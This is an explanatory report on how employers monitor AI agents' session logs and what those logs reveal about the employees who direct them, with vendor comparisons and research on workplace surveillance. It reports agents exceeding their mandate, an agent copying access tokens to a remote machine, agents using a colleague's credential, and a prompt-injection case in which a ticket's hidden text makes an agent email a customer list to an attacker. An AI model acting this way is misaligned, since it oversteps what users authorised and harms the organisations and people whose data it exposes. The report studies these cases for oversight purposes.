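# Monitoring AI agents at work and the privacy of the employees who direct them

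## Why does watching an AI agent also mean watching the employee who directs it?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools, such as file systems, email or databases. Employers commonly record what agents do so that they can catch errors, misuse and unrequested behaviour. An agent at work nearly always acts on an employee's instructions, and it often uses her permissions to access the company's systems. A full record of what the agent did therefore includes what she asked for, when she asked, how she worded it and how many attempts it took.

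### How an agent gets its instructions and its access

A language model by itself produces only text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that acts on some of that text. For example, the model writes a request to open a file, the program opens the file and returns its contents, and the model uses them to choose its next step. This loop repeats until the model indicates that it has finished or something stops it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, stresses that agents pursue loosely specified goals and run without continuous human intervention.

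Employees instruct AI agents in ordinary language. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online sign-in), contrasts this with older software, where a click or a completed form leaves a clear, auditable sign of what the user wants. An agent may have to work out its task from a typed sentence, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread. How much authority the employee meant to give it is then open to interpretation, and anyone who later checks that interpretation has to read what the employee gave the agent.

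An agent also usually gets its access through the employee. In a common arrangement, she signs in with her company account, and a server issues the agent a token, a digital pass that limits what its holder may do. The agent presents the token to each tool it calls. OAuth is the usual standard for this, and many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and outside software. A carefully designed system verifies both the software's identity and the employee's.

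### What a session log contains

A session log is the stored record of one agent task. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, lists typical fields. These include an identifier that links the messages of one conversation, the agent's name and version, the model, the reason the model stopped, and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure usage). A companion document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, adds the name of each tool, the arguments the agent passed to it and the result. An employer can link a session to the named employee who started it by matching the conversation with the company's sign-in records. This link, called attribution, also bears on whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, applies.

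Monitoring an AI agent can capture both content and metadata. Content is what somebody wrote or the agent retrieved, such as prompts, answers, tool arguments and results. Metadata covers who, when, which tool, how long and at what cost. OpenTelemetry recommends recording tool names and token counts, but it leaves out the optional content fields by default and warns that they may hold sensitive information. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead want comprehensive logging by default, with tool results in human-readable form and monitoring that includes user prompts, although they concede that much of the resulting data is repetitive or unnecessary for oversight. Commercial products fall between these positions.

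### Where the call for logs came from

Calls for such records predate most of the agents now used in offices. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed agent identifiers, which tell other parties they are dealing with an agent and perhaps whose it is; real-time monitoring, which flags or blocks bad behaviour as it happens; and activity logs, which help investigators work out afterwards what went wrong. The paper noted that real-time monitoring, unlike logging, does not require storing anything. Part of the appeal of logs was that an investigator could use them to tie an agent's behaviour to specific choices its user made.

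Chan and colleagues acknowledged that if agents stand in for people across many activities, information about the agents might be "tantamount to information about the users". Agents may be easier to watch than people, because everything they do passes through a single operator. The paper's concern about abuse was surveillance by governments and by the companies that run agents. It mentioned employers as an example of ordinary supervision, to show why visibility is useful.

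In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies to AI agents a problem long familiar to economists and courts, that people who act for others often know more than those they act for. The user is the principal and the software is the agent, and the user cannot easily see how the software exercises its discretion. Because conventional monitoring might fail against software of such speed and scale, Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure, with visibility as one of its principles. In a workplace, the employee who directs the software is herself an agent of her employer, so an employer who monitors her dealings with the software also sees how she does her own job.

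### A payroll analyst at 22:47

In an invented example, a payroll analyst starts an agent at 22:47 and asks it to compare November's overtime payments with the timesheets and list the mismatches. She tells it to do whatever it needs to, because the work has to be ready tonight and she has a hospital appointment in the morning. She corrects the agent twice, first when it uses the wrong month and then when it includes contractors. She stops it when it begins to alter the payment records instead of just listing the mismatches. Along the way, the agent has also used her account to open a file with the salaries of the whole company.

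| Field in the session log | What a safety reviewer learns | What a manager learns |
|---|---|---|
| User and conversation identifiers | Whose instructions and permissions applied | Who uses the agent, and how often |
| Start time and time of each message | The order of events, and whether she was there to approve a risky step | She works late, or left the job until the last evening |
| First prompt | The limits she set and the latitude she gave | How clearly she writes, and which parts of her job she hands over |
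| Mention of the hospital | Almost nothing, beyond a reason for the hurry | A health matter and a likely absence |
| Three corrections | What the agent misread, and whether it obeyed afterwards | She needed four attempts |
| Tool call that opens the salary file | Which file, after which instruction, and whether the task required it | Her account opened colleagues' pay data at night |
| Tool result | Which data came within the agent's reach | The salaries themselves |
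| Agent's final answer | Whether the agent reported truthfully what it had done | The quality of the work she is about to hand in |
| Model, tokens and duration | Signs of a loop or a runaway task | What the job cost, next to the same job by a colleague |

The rows are hard to divide between the reviewer and the manager. The reviewer needs the message times, even though they look like information for the manager. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses grading instructions that count it against an agent if it skips an obviously necessary confirmation while the user is present and responsive. To judge the attempt to alter the payment records, a reviewer therefore has to know whether the analyst was at her keyboard. The mention of the hospital is a better candidate for deletion, but it is in the same sentence as the permission to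 do whatever the agent needed to, and that permission matters a good deal.

### The agent's mandate lies in the employee's words

A reviewer cannot tell from the tool call alone whether the agent was wrong to open the salary file. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if it meets two conditions. The prompt does not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place that the testers marked as sensitive in advance. If the list of sensitive places included salaries, opening the file would meet the second condition, and the reviewer would have to read what the analyst typed to decide whether it also met the first.

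Lim and Neo measure agents against the user's "effective mandate": the literal request, any explicit limits, any permissive phrases and any approvals earlier in the session. A language model acts as judge, scoring from 1 to 10 both how far the agent exceeded the mandate and how serious the consequences were. The consequence score covers only actions outside the mandate, so an agent that wipes a live database because its user asked it to scores 1 on both. The judge has to quote permissive phrases word for word, so whoever reviews the verdict could also see the analyst's sentence. The judge would not count reading the salary file as overreach, because it treats reading without side effects as acceptable initiative. Researchers do not yet agree on where overreach begins, but both of these definitions start from the prompt.

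The prompt also affects what the agent does. Qu and colleagues ran coding agents on pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version spelled out what the user had consented to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped when given that statement, but its rate of overstepping rose to 17.1% without it. Every model they tested in both conditions and on more than one agent product overstepped more often without the statement, by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. An employer who wants to know why an agent went too far will therefore ask whether the employee left a gap in its instructions.

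The employee's corrections raise the same difficulty. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* and counted a failure only where the developer visibly objected or corrected the agent. Their software shortened long agent messages but kept every user message whole, because the user's words show what she intended. Of the episodes where an agent misread its user's intent, 44.10% involved a prompt that left out something important.

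Corrections are a poor measure of skill, though a manager might use that figure to justify treating them as one. Two experts who labelled the causes of 100 failures agreed on only 65% of them, so even people who study these sessions for a living often disagree about whether the agent or the instruction was at fault. Three corrections are also not unusual. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which users pushed back in 41% of turns. All of this evidence comes from programming, and payroll staff may behave differently.

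If a reviewer finds that an agent followed its instructions, the reviewer also learns that the employee asked for what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical insider who tells a maintenance agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent has the necessary permissions and does both. A reviewer who clears the agent therefore identifies the insider as responsible. The payroll analyst did nothing wrong, but a reviewer can establish that only by reading what she wrote.

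### Whose action was it?

The session log separates the analyst's messages from the agent's tool calls, but other systems' logs may not separate her actions from the agent's. The payroll database keeps its own log, and if the agent signed in with her credential, that log lists her as the person who opened the salary file. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes such an action as "indistinguishable, in every downstream log," from the person's own. A manager or an auditor who sees only the database log has no reason to suspect that an agent was involved.

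The name attached to an agent's action can even belong to someone who took no part in it. Lim and Neo simulated continuations of real coding sessions in which the agent's own credential failed and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Three recent models picked up the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions, depending on the model.

*Artificial Id* (2026) concludes that a credential is weak evidence of what anybody authorized when an agent chooses its own next steps under a standing instruction. It calls for a record that links the user's delegation to the agent's identity, the tool, and the resulting change. According to *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), ordinary logs record individual actions correctly but are generally not enough to reconstruct which actions belonged to which delegation.

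The Australian Signals Directorate wants every agent to have its own cryptographic identity, and South recommends "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which the agent proves both what it is and whom it acts for. The database log would then distinguish the analyst's clicks from the agent's calls, but it would still contain her name. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of these technologies, describes credentials that bind an agent to its owner so that the chain of accountability ends at a human being or an organization. Better attribution protects an employee from blame for things she did not do, but it also creates a more exact record of what she delegated and when.

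### Safety, security and management

Employers have three reasons to open a session log. One is to check whether the agent misbehaved. Safety telemetry is the data an organization gathers from running agents to detect harmful, insecure or misaligned behaviour. Since nobody can read every session, an automated monitor, often another language model, goes through them and flags some for human review. Lim and Neo recount cases that Anthropic and OpenAI caught this way in their own internal traffic. In one, a model called GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a job that the user had only asked it to keep alive.

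Security staff want to know whether somebody stole data or abused an account. An intruder who takes control of a trusted agent inherits its permissions, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that the audit trail will then look legitimate. In the payroll case, a security reviewer would want to know whether the analyst was at the keyboard at 22:47, and would compare that time with her usual working hours. Security monitoring is therefore more intrusive than safety monitoring in one respect, because it requires information about how she normally behaves.

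Managers ask who uses the agent, how much that use costs and what it produces. They can learn much of this from metadata. OpenTelemetry's default settings omit content, so a safety reviewer would not see the prompt or even the name of the file, but a manager could still see the analyst's hours, tools and token counts. Employers could also measure results. Tang and colleagues cite a study of coding sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version, and an employer whose logs link each session to an employee could calculate the same percentage for each person.

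Secondary use means using data gathered for one purpose, such as safety, for another, such as judging performance. With session logs, this requires no new collection and hardly any effort. A team leader who opens the payroll session to find out why it cost so much will also read about the hospital.

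## What can employers see in agent logs today?

Whether a team leader can open the payroll analyst's session depends on the product, the administrator's settings and the team leader's role in the system. Vendors publish these details in their help pages and change them often, so secondary accounts of the same product tend to contradict each other. Most products give the employer several views of the same work. Some show only counts, such as messages sent or dollars spent, usually with the employees' names. Others reproduce the session word for word.

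Suppose the analyst used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, on Claude Enterprise, the company's plan for large organizations. The plan's highest-ranking administrator is the Primary Owner, followed by Owners and then Admins.

### Usage figures by name

An employer can see who uses the agent most without reading any prompts. According to Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans*, the ordinary dashboard lists the top members by number of chats. For Claude Code, it adds a list of top spenders and a leaderboard based on pull requests (proposed code changes) or lines of code. Owners can also download a spreadsheet with each person's email address, requests, tokens and spending on each model. Admins on the Enterprise plan can see all of this except the spending.

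Other software can retrieve similar figures through the Analytics API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. The figures include counts of each user's conversations, messages, uploaded files, Cowork sessions and tool actions, along with rankings of users by tokens used and dollars spent. Anthropic's *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API* suggests that customers map the results against their organization charts. Activity figures go back 90 days, and cost figures go back 365. Only the Primary Owner can create the access key.

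None of this includes prompt text. The daily activity counts would show that the analyst ran a Cowork session and how many tool actions it took, but not that she started it at 22:47 or that it was about overtime. Employees can sometimes check their own figures. Since July 2026, this has been on by default for Anthropic's Enterprise customers who pay by usage, but an Owner can turn it off.

OpenAI offers much the same. Its *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes an export with one row per employee, containing the employee's name, email address, number of messages and rank within the company by message count. A separate feature, Task insights, sorts conversations into broad kinds of work and shows only totals. It is on by default, but if a customer has OpenAI store its data in the European Union, a workspace owner has to switch it on. One of its charts omits synced groups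 with fewer than ten members.

### Smart Reports

In autumn 2026 Anthropic introduced smart reports, which give administrators more than counts. *Get started with smart reports* explains that an administrator picks a team, a period within the last 28 days, the products to cover and any questions the report should answer. Claude then reads a sample of the transcripts, groups them by type of work and output, and reports its findings with the cost of each group. The feature is in beta, available only to Enterprise customers, and off until an Owner turns it on.

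Much of a report covers what the team as a whole used Claude for, what an average session cost for each kind of output, and what got in the way, such as a failed tool or repeated rework. But the reader can also click on a kind of work and open its individual sessions, ranked by cost, each with a date and a one-paragraph summary. Other parts list the most expensive sessions and those that scored highest on complexity, time saved and required expertise. The payroll session, with its wrong month and unwanted contractors, could easily appear as an example of rework. It could also be missing, because Claude reads only a sample, so a manager cannot treat the report as a full account of anybody's work.

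By default, the report replaces names with "User" and omits the session's identifier. An Owner can make names available through an organization-wide setting. Even then, the report opens with names hidden, and revealing them creates a log entry. When an administrator shares a report, recipients can reveal names only if the administrator also allows it.

These steps protect an employee better from a distant executive than from her own team leader. Owners can let team leads and department heads run reports on their own groups without making them administrators, and Anthropic gives no minimum team size in its guide. In a payroll team of four, a dated summary about November's overtime would identify the analyst no matter what label appeared beside it.

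Anthropic also restricts certain topics, and customers cannot switch these restrictions off. Nobody can put a custom question to a report about any of them, and Claude uses sessions that it identifies as involving them only for aggregate figures, without a summary. The topics are:

- protected characteristics, such as race, religion, age and disability
- physical and mental health, including pregnancy, medication and medical leave
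- union activity, including coworkers' discussions of pay or working conditions
- harassment complaints, whistleblower reports and privileged legal matters
- political or religious views
- family, relationships, money troubles and other private matters
- feelings about a named person, or that person's morale

The report gives personal conversations somewhat more protection by leaving out individual sessions and names. It still counts these conversations, together with off-topic sessions, and lists their total cost under inefficiencies.

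All of this depends on Claude recognizing the topic. The analyst's session is hard to classify because it is an ordinary payroll task with one remark about a hospital. Unless Claude classes the session as a health matter, the team leader gets a summary that may mention the hospital. Anthropic gives no error rate for this classification in the guide.

Anthropic warns customers not to use Smart Reports to evaluate individual performance or make employment decisions, but no technical barrier prevents them from doing so. A manager who can reveal names can read the summaries to appraise employees, and the log will record only that someone revealed the names.

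The feature drew criticism almost at once. In the Futurism article *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, Wilkins (2026) doubts that the anonymity will hold, because people had easily used common language models to re-identify an earlier set of supposedly anonymized Anthropic data. He also objects that managers can sort the work by cost, which lets them monitor how efficient each employee appears.

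The doubt about anonymity is somewhat misplaced, because an employer that wants names doesn't need to break the anonymity; an Owner can allow them. The objection about cost is stronger, because the ranking is built into the report and the warning against individual evaluation doesn't remove it. Wilkins does not mention the restricted topics, or that the feature is off by default. Smart Reports are the most guarded view of employees' sessions that Anthropic sells. An employer that wants to read the analyst's actual words can use the Compliance API.

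### The Compliance API

The Compliance API is for security, legal and compliance staff. For a Cowork or Claude Code session, it returns the employee's prompts, Claude's answers, the tool calls and the text of their results, all linked to a user identifier and an email address. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* states that credentials and personal data are not masked. A reviewer would therefore see the whole sentence about the hospital and much of the salary file. The API cuts off tool results at 10,000 bytes by default, but the reviewer can request about a hundred times as much.

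The transcript gives a safety reviewer everything the analyst typed, but it is missing some information, mostly about the agent. It never includes the model's written reasoning, which might have explained why the agent began to alter the payment records. For sessions on the employee's own computer, it also omits the system prompt, the instructions the software gives the model before the employee types anything. The transcript covers only what reached Anthropic's servers, so it shows what Claude tried to do on the computer but doesn't confirm what happened there.

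Access is narrower than for Smart Reports. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only the Primary Owner can turn on the API. Owners can then create keys for their own organization, but Admins cannot see the settings page. A team leader would need someone else to give her the transcript. Each query is also recorded, according to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, but the record identifies the key used, so if several people share a key, it does not show which of them read about the hospital.

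Recording starts when the Primary Owner turns the interface on. Anthropic then keeps transcripts of sessions run on employees' computers for six years, unless the company sets a different period. According to an Anthropic training course for administrators, the shortest period they can choose is 30 days. Sessions that run in the cloud have no default period. Employees have limited control over these records. A conversation they delete in the Claude add-ins for Excel or Word disappears from their own screen but stays in the company's record until the retention period ends. Sessions under zero data retention, a contract setting under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, do not appear in the record.

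The company also gets a feed of individual events, such as the start of a chat. The sample record in Anthropic's *Compliance API* contains the employee's email address, IP address and browser type. Anthropic keeps these events for six years, even if the company has chosen a shorter period for conversations.

Anthropic's current documentation shows that the Compliance API provides conversation content, although *Claude Enterprise*, an online comparison of the two interfaces, says that neither does. The mistake is understandable. Anthropic added full session transcripts for Cowork and Claude Code in a later extension, announced in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, and the API still excludes prompts that a company's own programs send through Anthropic's developer platform.

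### Telemetry that the employer collects itself

Claude Code can also send a stream of events straight to the employer's own servers in the OpenTelemetry format. Anthropic's *Monitoring* says that an administrator must configure this export, which by default includes the length of each prompt and response but not the text. The default export also leaves out tool arguments and the names of many outside tools, which is stricter than OpenTelemetry's recommendation to record tool names.

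When developers sign in to Claude Code with a Claude account, every logged event includes their email address, and a company that doesn't want it must filter it out. Claude Code has no separate account, so its commands and file edits are logged under the developer who started the session. Anthropic suggests that companies use counts of lines of code to measure productivity and set alerts for high session volume from specific users.

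An administrator can add the missing content one setting at a time. One setting adds prompts, along with responses unless the administrator excludes them separately. Another adds commands and file paths. The broadest setting exports the complete exchange with the model, including the whole conversation history, except for the model's reasoning, which Claude Code always removes. These records are stored on the employer's own systems, so the employer decides how long to keep them.

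Sources differ on what Cowork exports by default. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, says that the export "includes full details automatically". Anthropic now says that current versions of the desktop app send only metadata unless the employer enables content, while some older versions send prompts and answers unless the employer restricts them. These statements can both be true of different installations, so a company has to check which version its staff are running. In either case, the metadata includes email addresses and the paths of folders employees have connected, and folder names can be revealing.

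### Microsoft and OpenAI

If a company has auditing switched on, Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, automatically writes an audit entry whenever an employee uses Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. According to Microsoft's documentation, the entry records who used Copilot, when and in which application, the name of any agent involved, and the files, emails or sites that Copilot opened to produce its answer. It also flags apparent attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Microsoft says Purview keeps these entries for 180 days by default.

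Microsoft says in one training text that the audit logs include submitted prompts, but in another that auditing does not record the actual prompts or responses. The field list supports the second version, since an audit entry holds only an identifier for each message. Purview stores the text in a hidden folder in the employee's own mailbox. Microsoft says that neither employees nor administrators are meant to open this folder directly, but that compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery tools, which are used to find evidence in legal disputes and investigations. Purview's activity explorer can also display prompts and responses.

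Deleting a chat does not necessarily remove it from that folder. If the company keeps messages for 30 days and an employee deletes a prompt on day 10, compliance staff can still find it until the 30 days end and the system clears it. If a company chooses to delete everything after one day, the text may still remain for up to 16 days. When an employee leaves, any messages under a retention policy remain searchable in an inactive mailbox.

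OpenAI's logs for corporate customers include the text of conversations. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says that only a workspace owner can grant access to messages, and that the log platform keeps its data for 30 days. Customers can keep the logs longer by downloading them continuously and storing them under their own retention policies. Employees can lock a chat with a PIN, but the PIN applies only inside ChatGPT, and the messages still go into the company's log.

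ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for general office tasks, leaves a more lopsided record. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation that the logs capture "Work user prompts and agent responses". *Securing ChatGPT Work* (Harmonic Security, 2026), a guide for security staff, reports from the same documentation that the logs do not capture files, actions or tool calls.

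Harmonic Security gives an example of the consequences. An employee asks the agent to sort new support tickets and update the customer database. One ticket contains hidden instructions to export the customer list and email it to an attacker, and the agent follows them using the employee's access. The compliance log contains the employee's harmless request and the agent's reply, but not the export or the email. The company would have to find those in the database and mail system logs. The compliance log is therefore poor evidence of the agent's misbehaviour, even though it records the employee's side of the conversation in full.

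### Claude sessions in security software

Many companies pass these logs to a central security system, where analysts compare them with records from elsewhere. *TrendAI adds Claude session visibility for security teams* (Veloso, 2 October 2026) reports that the security vendor TrendAI has connected its Vision One platform to transcripts from Claude Code and Cowork. Analysts can see prompts, responses and tool calls, linked to verified users, next to data from the company's computers, networks and sign-in systems. TrendAI says this is meant to let analysts check whether an agent made a tool call outside its limits and trace a session to a particular user.

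The content is the same as what the Compliance API already returned, but a company can now match it with other records. Anthropic lists the fields in its event feed that can be used for matching: the user identifier, email address, IP address, device and time. With these, an analyst could tell whether the payroll session at 22:47 came from the office or from the employee's home connection. *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* also lists a product that loads Claude chats and agent sessions into an "insider risk" platform, which looks for threats among a company's own staff.

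The transfer also creates a second copy of the session records, which Vision One customers can retain for compliance purposes. Deleting the records in Claude does not delete them from an archive that the company keeps elsewhere. The limits on who may hold a Compliance API key also don't apply to transcripts in the security system, where the company's own permissions determine who can read them.

The table gives the position as the vendors' pages described it in late 2026.

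| Product | Content visible | Names visible | Default | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude dashboards and Analytics API | None; counts and costs | Yes | Dashboard available; API needs a key | Activity 90 days, costs 365 days through the API |
| Claude Smart Reports | Summaries of sampled sessions, except on restricted topics | Only if an Owner allows it and the viewer reveals them | Off | Covers up to 28 days; administrators can delete reports |
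| Claude Compliance API | Prompts, answers, tool calls and results | Yes | Off until the Primary Owner enables it | Six years for sessions on employees' computers, or the company's own period |
| Claude Code telemetry | None at first; prompts, answers and tool details optional | Yes, with a Claude sign-in | Off | Employer decides |
| Microsoft Purview audit | None; names of files that Copilot opened | Yes | On where auditing is on | 180 days |
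| Copilot messages in Purview | Prompts and answers | Yes | Copied to a hidden mailbox folder | Employer's policy |
| ChatGPT workspace analytics | None; counts and ranks | Yes | Available to administrators and analytics viewers | Administrator picks the dates |
| OpenAI compliance logs | Prompts and answers; no tool calls for ChatGPT Work | Yes | Needs a key with an owner's permission | 30 days, longer if exported |
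| TrendAI Vision One | Prompts, answers and tool calls from Claude | Yes | Needs the Compliance API | Customer's own copy |

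## What happens to employees when agent logs are used to judge them?

An employer that keeps agent logs for safety already has most of the data it would need to appraise the people who direct the agents. Several employers now count AI use or output per person, and a few use the counts when deciding on promotions and dismissals. There is little direct evidence on how this affects employees, because most research on workplace monitoring is about phone calls, keystrokes and location.

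### From a safety record to a performance review

Suppose the payroll analyst's employer turned on session logs to catch agents that exceed their instructions. A reviewer reads the session from 22:47, sees that the agent began altering payment records, and closes the case. Two months later the finance department asks why the AI bill has doubled, and an administrator adds each session's cost to the same table. Nobody objects, because the company has to pay the bill.

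Once each session has a price, someone ranks users by cost. The analyst moves up the list because her session cost three times as much as a colleague's similar job, after the agent started with the wrong month and then included contractors. The list doesn't show that she caught both mistakes and stopped the agent before it damaged the payroll. In the spring her team leader, who has four appraisals to write and few other figures to use, adds a line to hers about inefficient use of AI tools.

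This is secondary use, and the company lost context at each step. The safety reviewer saw the whole session, the finance department saw only its cost, and the team leader saw only a position on a list. European data protection law restricts such changes of purpose, but the people in this story would hardly notice they were making one.

Using three times the usual tokens in a session could have helped her at another company. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), mentions companies that promote "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. Such a company might have seen her session as a sign of enthusiasm.

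Software also makes small failings easy to add up. *When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper for the National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights group, describes how employers can use monitoring software to flag infractions that a human manager would probably have missed and to total minor ones for use in discipline. An automated monitor that reads agent sessions also produces flags. These concern the agent, but each comes from a session with an employee's name on it, so an employer could total a year of flags for each employee with one database query.

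### Employers that count AI use

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo he made public that performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use. In a podcast interview that August, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given his engineers until the end of the week to start using AI coding assistants, and then fired some who had no good reason for not doing so. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consultancy Accenture was recording how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools each week, and would consider regular use when choosing people for leadership roles. The policy exempted staff in some European countries.

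All three employers were measuring adoption, which is weak evidence of the quality of anyone's work. Log-ins are an especially weak measure, because an employee can open the tool and close it again without using it. The News International's *Does your company know what employees put into ai tools?* (2026) quotes an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, describing a scene he says he has watched at a dozen companies. A chief executive celebrates that 90% of staff logged in to a new AI tool within a month, then someone from the legal department asks what they are typing into it, and nobody knows. The Teramind executive has an interest in the conclusion that companies should look more closely, but his anecdote is equally good evidence that they should stop treating log-ins as an achievement.

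Output per person is a more ambitious measure, and Anthropic has calculated it for its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts as agents spread. It also tracked the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This was economic research, but an employer that can link AI adoption to output for a study can also do so for a performance review. Hiring managers at the company have also begun to put more weight on autonomy and judgment than on technical expertise, and those qualities are hard to measure by counting code or contracts.

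For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists then conducted 66 interviews at 58 other businesses that use Claude. *Can My Boss See This?* (Heil, 2026), an essay by a consultant who runs workshops on Microsoft's Copilot, quotes that study's passages on monitoring. An operations supervisor began each morning with an AI report that showed how much each of the 12 people on his team had processed and how many mistakes they had made. If someone fell behind, he could ask what had happened in that hour. At another firm, an agent scored customer-service transcripts on dozens of aspects of performance and sent the results to a dashboard.

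The supervisor questioned people about their figures, but managers at the other firm did not take the scores seriously, because a two-year-old model had produced them. Both cases involved AI evaluating human work, not an employer reading the logs of agents that employees direct. An engineering executive in the same study said that people now want to make their work legible to "the agents your manager uses" as well as to the manager.

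### Has anyone lost a job over a prompt?

At the end of September 2026, Illingworth wrote that no employer had been shown to have read what an employee typed into an enterprise AI tool and disciplined them for it. A Dutch case reported eight weeks later comes close to being a counterexample. IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026) reports that an employer checked the work laptop of a consultant on sick leave, found ChatGPT conversations about negotiating severance, and dismissed him immediately. The court held that using the laptop while on sick leave was blameworthy but not serious enough for immediate dismissal, and awarded him £6,517.42.

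Illingworth's claim may still be true as he worded it, because the employer found the chats on a laptop, and they may have come from a personal ChatGPT account rather than a company one. Either way, the employer read what the consultant had typed to an AI system and dismissed him over it. Known cases are also a poor guide to how often this happens, because an employee may never learn that a manager read her prompts, and most people who lose their jobs do not go to court.

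Illingworth also describes a case at the British telecoms company BT. After a single report of misuse at its contact centre in Dundee, BT searched three months of Teams messages and dismissed two employees for gross misconduct. It took them a year to win their claims for unfair dismissal, and they were awarded £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found that the managers had "approached matters with a completely closed mind".

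Metadata can mislead an employer too. On 7 July 2026 a court in The Hague set aside a summary dismissal that rested on covert analysis of an employee's log-in and log-out times. *Login monitoring and summary dismissal*, an account of the judgment by the law firm Law & More, reports the court's view that absence from the company network is not proof that the employee did no work. The same caution applies to agent logs. An employee who gives an agent a long task and then spends two hours on the phone with a client would look idle in the log, while one who leaves an agent running overnight might look unusually hard-working.

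### What studies of monitoring have found

The most systematic evidence predates workplace agents. In 2022 Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of earlier studies, covering 70 independent samples of monitored workers. They expressed each relationship as a correlation, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
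|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour at work | 0.09 |

On average, therefore, monitoring was almost unrelated to performance. It was linked to slightly higher stress and slightly lower satisfaction, but the correlation of 0.11 with stress accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress. König's 2025 review of the research also found little evidence that electronic surveillance improves performance, and he told Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) that monitoring "isn't going to matter as much as employers assume".

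California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health*, a policy brief from a federally funded research centre, describes worse effects. It says that non-stop tracking is strongly linked to poor mental health and recommends banning it. The brief and the meta-analysis can both be right if constant tracking is much harder on people than average monitoring. Agent logs fall between these two kinds of monitoring, because they record everything during a session and nothing outside it. They come closer to constant tracking as an employee does more of her job through agents.

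Workers put more weight on how managers use the data. IELCC, a labour research centre at the University of California, Riverside, found that Californians under AI surveillance reported more stress, pressure to meet quotas and fear of discipline, with logistics workers especially affected. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) describes Lannie Duong, a pharmacist who advised patients with chronic illnesses, often through interpreters. Her employer timed her calls and appointments and questioned in performance evaluations why she took so long. The timings may have been accurate, but appointments through an interpreter take longer. Duong felt distrusted, went on medical leave, and says she lost her job afterwards.

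*Bossware Comes to California*, a report that the Berkeley Labor Center published with other research and labour organizations in October 2026, collects more such accounts. According to Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, the report draws on the experience of 25 workers in fields from hospitality and sanitation to health care and software engineering, and names dozens of monitoring products. It describes employers secretly tracking workers' emotional states, and workers who lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to. The accounts show that people in very different jobs have trouble contesting what the software recorded, but 25 accounts cannot establish how common these practices are, and the coalition that published them wants regulation. Much of the report concerns biometric data, such as faces, voices and eye movements, which agent logs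 do not normally contain.

Almost all surveyed workers would like the law to require employers to disclose AI monitoring, according to Cawley (2026), in *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI*. This support doesn't show how people behave once they know they are being watched, and an employer could meet such a requirement with a notice that nobody reads.

Anthropic's interviews are the most detailed evidence on AI at work specifically, although they were not designed to measure the effects of monitoring. The executives valued more accurate feedback but also saw a risk of surveillance. One spoke of a "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. According to Heil, Anthropic notes that its usage policy requires employers to disclose monitoring of their staff. The employers in the study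 seemed to follow this rule, and some monitored staff without Claude. The companies were all Anthropic customers in the United States and not a random sample.

Heil expects employees to change their behaviour just because they can't rule out that a manager is reading their logs. They may choose safer prompts, experiment less and keep the messy parts of their work off the record. He bases this on the work of the philosopher Michel Foucault and on how often people in his workshops ask whether their boss can see what they do, so it is only a plausible hypothesis.

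The interviews contain one sign of concealment. An executive found that employees would not tell him how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. Huxiu connects this to who benefits from AI. Among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly benefited employees and only 1% gave them more rest. An employee who expects any time she saves to be filled with more work has a good reason to hide it, and a log of her sessions makes that harder.

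### What agent logs add to the risk

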